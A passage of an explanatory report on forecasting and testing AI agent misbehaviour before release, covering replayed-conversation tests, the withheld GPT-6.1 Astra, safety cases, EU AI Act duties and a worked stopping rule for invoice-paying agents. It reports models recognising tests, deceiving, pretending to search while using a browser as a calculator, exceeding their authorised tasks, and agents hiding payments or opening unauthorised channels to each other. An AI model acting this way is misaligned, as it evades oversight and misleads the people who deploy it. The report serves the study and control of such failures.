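Replaying conversations largely solved the problem of models recognizing tests. When asked whether a conversation came from a test, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. In 13 cases, a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, predicted it correctly in 7.

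For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better on average than assuming that each of 20 types of misbehaviour would remain as common as before (p = 0.66). Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which should be easier to correct than changes in what users ask. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

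New or rare behaviour is harder to forecast. If a behaviour never appeared in about 700,000 responses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000 on its rate. Williams and colleagues claimed only that they would notice new types of misbehaviour that occurred at least 2.86 times per 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 examples on average. They assumed their audit would reliably notice a behaviour with ten examples, and the chance of getting fewer than ten is 0.5%. With up to ten unknown types, the risk of missing at least one is as much as 5%.

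They suggest sampling risky situations more heavily to estimate the rates of rarer failures. For example, if all failures come from an identifiable 1% of tasks, 1,500 runs on those tasks without a failure would show that the overall failure rate is below about 0.002%. Ordinary sampling would need 150,000 runs without a failure to show the same. This works only if the developer knows which situations are risky.

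Replaying conversations is much harder for a team. If one agent writes a different message, its teammates may respond differently, and the rest of the recorded exchange no longer applies. A developer could instead run the whole team again and simulate only the outside world. OpenAI has done something similar for single coding agents by having another model imitate their tools. When the imitating model had enough information about the original task, a model asked to tell the real run from the simulated one chose wrongly 49.5% of the time. Whether this approach would forecast a team's behaviour is still an open question.

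### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can also support a decision without forecasting an exact rate. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. However, it was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the decision as a trade-off.

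Comparing the model with its predecessor gave OpenAI a practical standard, because the company didn't have to decide what rate of deception would be acceptable in general. But Jain's quoted remarks include no rates, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model was. No one can check the forecast either, because customers never used the model. Developers that release only the models that pass their tests will learn how often the tests are too lenient, but rarely how often they are too strict.

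Delay is another drawback. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Waiting can also reduce safety if the new model behaves better than the one people already use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Delaying GPT-6 Astra would have kept people on GPT-5.6 Sol, but when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, they already had the better-behaved GPT-6 Astra.

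A limited release may also provide better data than any laboratory test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small group of employees using a model that could work for long periods encountered failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use.

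This is a good reason to release systems in stages, but it doesn't remove the need for earlier tests. Somebody has to bear the consequences of any failure during a limited release. A limited release may also include too few runs to reveal rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, a release of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of revealing it.

### Connecting the evidence to a decision

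A developer still has to explain why its test results justify a particular use. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For agents that pay invoices, the main claim might be that they will attempt an unauthorised payment in fewer than 1 in 500 runs. The developer would support that claim with separate claims about test results, permissions and monitoring, each with its own evidence.

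*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases in decisions to develop or deploy advanced models. OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. *Towards safety cases* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

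The guidelines recommend limits on test recognition beyond which further work would stop, records that agents can't alter, and monitoring that automatically pauses a run. They cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, and leave out internal and public deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from. This directly tests the weakness behind the July attack, but doesn't measure how a customer's agents will work together.

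Outside assessors could make these arguments more credible. OpenAI signed agreements with four in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's work will include examining whether monitors would detect a model covertly working against its developer. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but can't remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

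A safety case for a group of agents also needs evidence about correlated failures. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that showing models lack a consistent hidden goal isn't enough, because a situation many agents share could make them all misbehave at once. A developer could test for this by exposing whole teams to the same misleading file or bad example and counting how many agents follow it.

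### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act already contains some of these ideas. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Providers of systems for these uses must test them before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance, but the Act doesn't prescribe a failure rate. After release, providers must collect performance data and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

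These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's high-risk rules include no specific test for groups of agents. If a company sells a team of agents as one product, the duty to test should cover the whole team, because the Act regulates the system and not just the model inside it. When agents from different companies interact, however, no provider clearly has to test the combination in advance. The closest provision requires monitoring after release to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems.

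Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released, but to internal use only in some cases, when the risk comes from models getting around oversight.

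The Act also allows providers to test many high-risk systems in real conditions for up to six months, with one possible extension, before full release. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions during the test.

### A release with a forecast and a stopping rule

Suppose a company wants a team of three agents to check and pay its suppliers' invoices, handling one invoice per run. It will accept attempted unauthorised payments in at most 1 in 500 runs (0.2%).

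The company first fixes the configuration and runs the team on past invoices, including some with missing or contradictory information. It then writes down a forecast of the success rate, the number of messages per run and the rate of unauthorised payments, with a range for each. An independent person keeps a copy so nobody can change the forecast later.

During the limited release, the agents prepare payments but an employee approves each one. An unauthorised payment counts as a failure even if the employee stops it. The company ends the release at the fourth failure, and gives the agents more freedom only if they complete 3,900 runs with three failures or fewer. If runs are independent, the rule works as follows:

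| True failure rate | Expected failures in 3,900 runs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 45% |
| 0.2% | 7.8 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 19.5 | Less than 0.01% |

A team at the maximum acceptable failure rate would pass only 5% of the time, while one that fails a quarter as often would usually pass. The drawback, also shown in the table, is that the trial would stop a team with half the maximum rate more often than not. If the company receives 200 invoices per working day, the trial takes about four weeks.

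Some events should stop the release the first time they happen, such as an agent hiding a payment or opening an unauthorised channel to other agents. Software should enforce this automatically. OpenAI's responders saw the agents' message board in June, but the tests continued. An unexpected rise in messages needs investigation even if no payment has gone wrong, because the forecast was wrong in a way that could matter later.

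The trial has weaknesses that the company can reduce but not eliminate. Misreading one supplier's invoice format could cause many failures together, so the company should include many suppliers and allow for correlation between invoices from the same supplier. Employees will miss some bad payments, so a second person should recheck a sample. Agents may also act differently once nobody approves their work, so the next stage should let them pay only small invoices, with a one-day delay and a cap on total daily payments. The cap limits the loss from failures too rare for the trial to reveal. A new model or a substantial change to the instructions would require a new forecast and another limited release.
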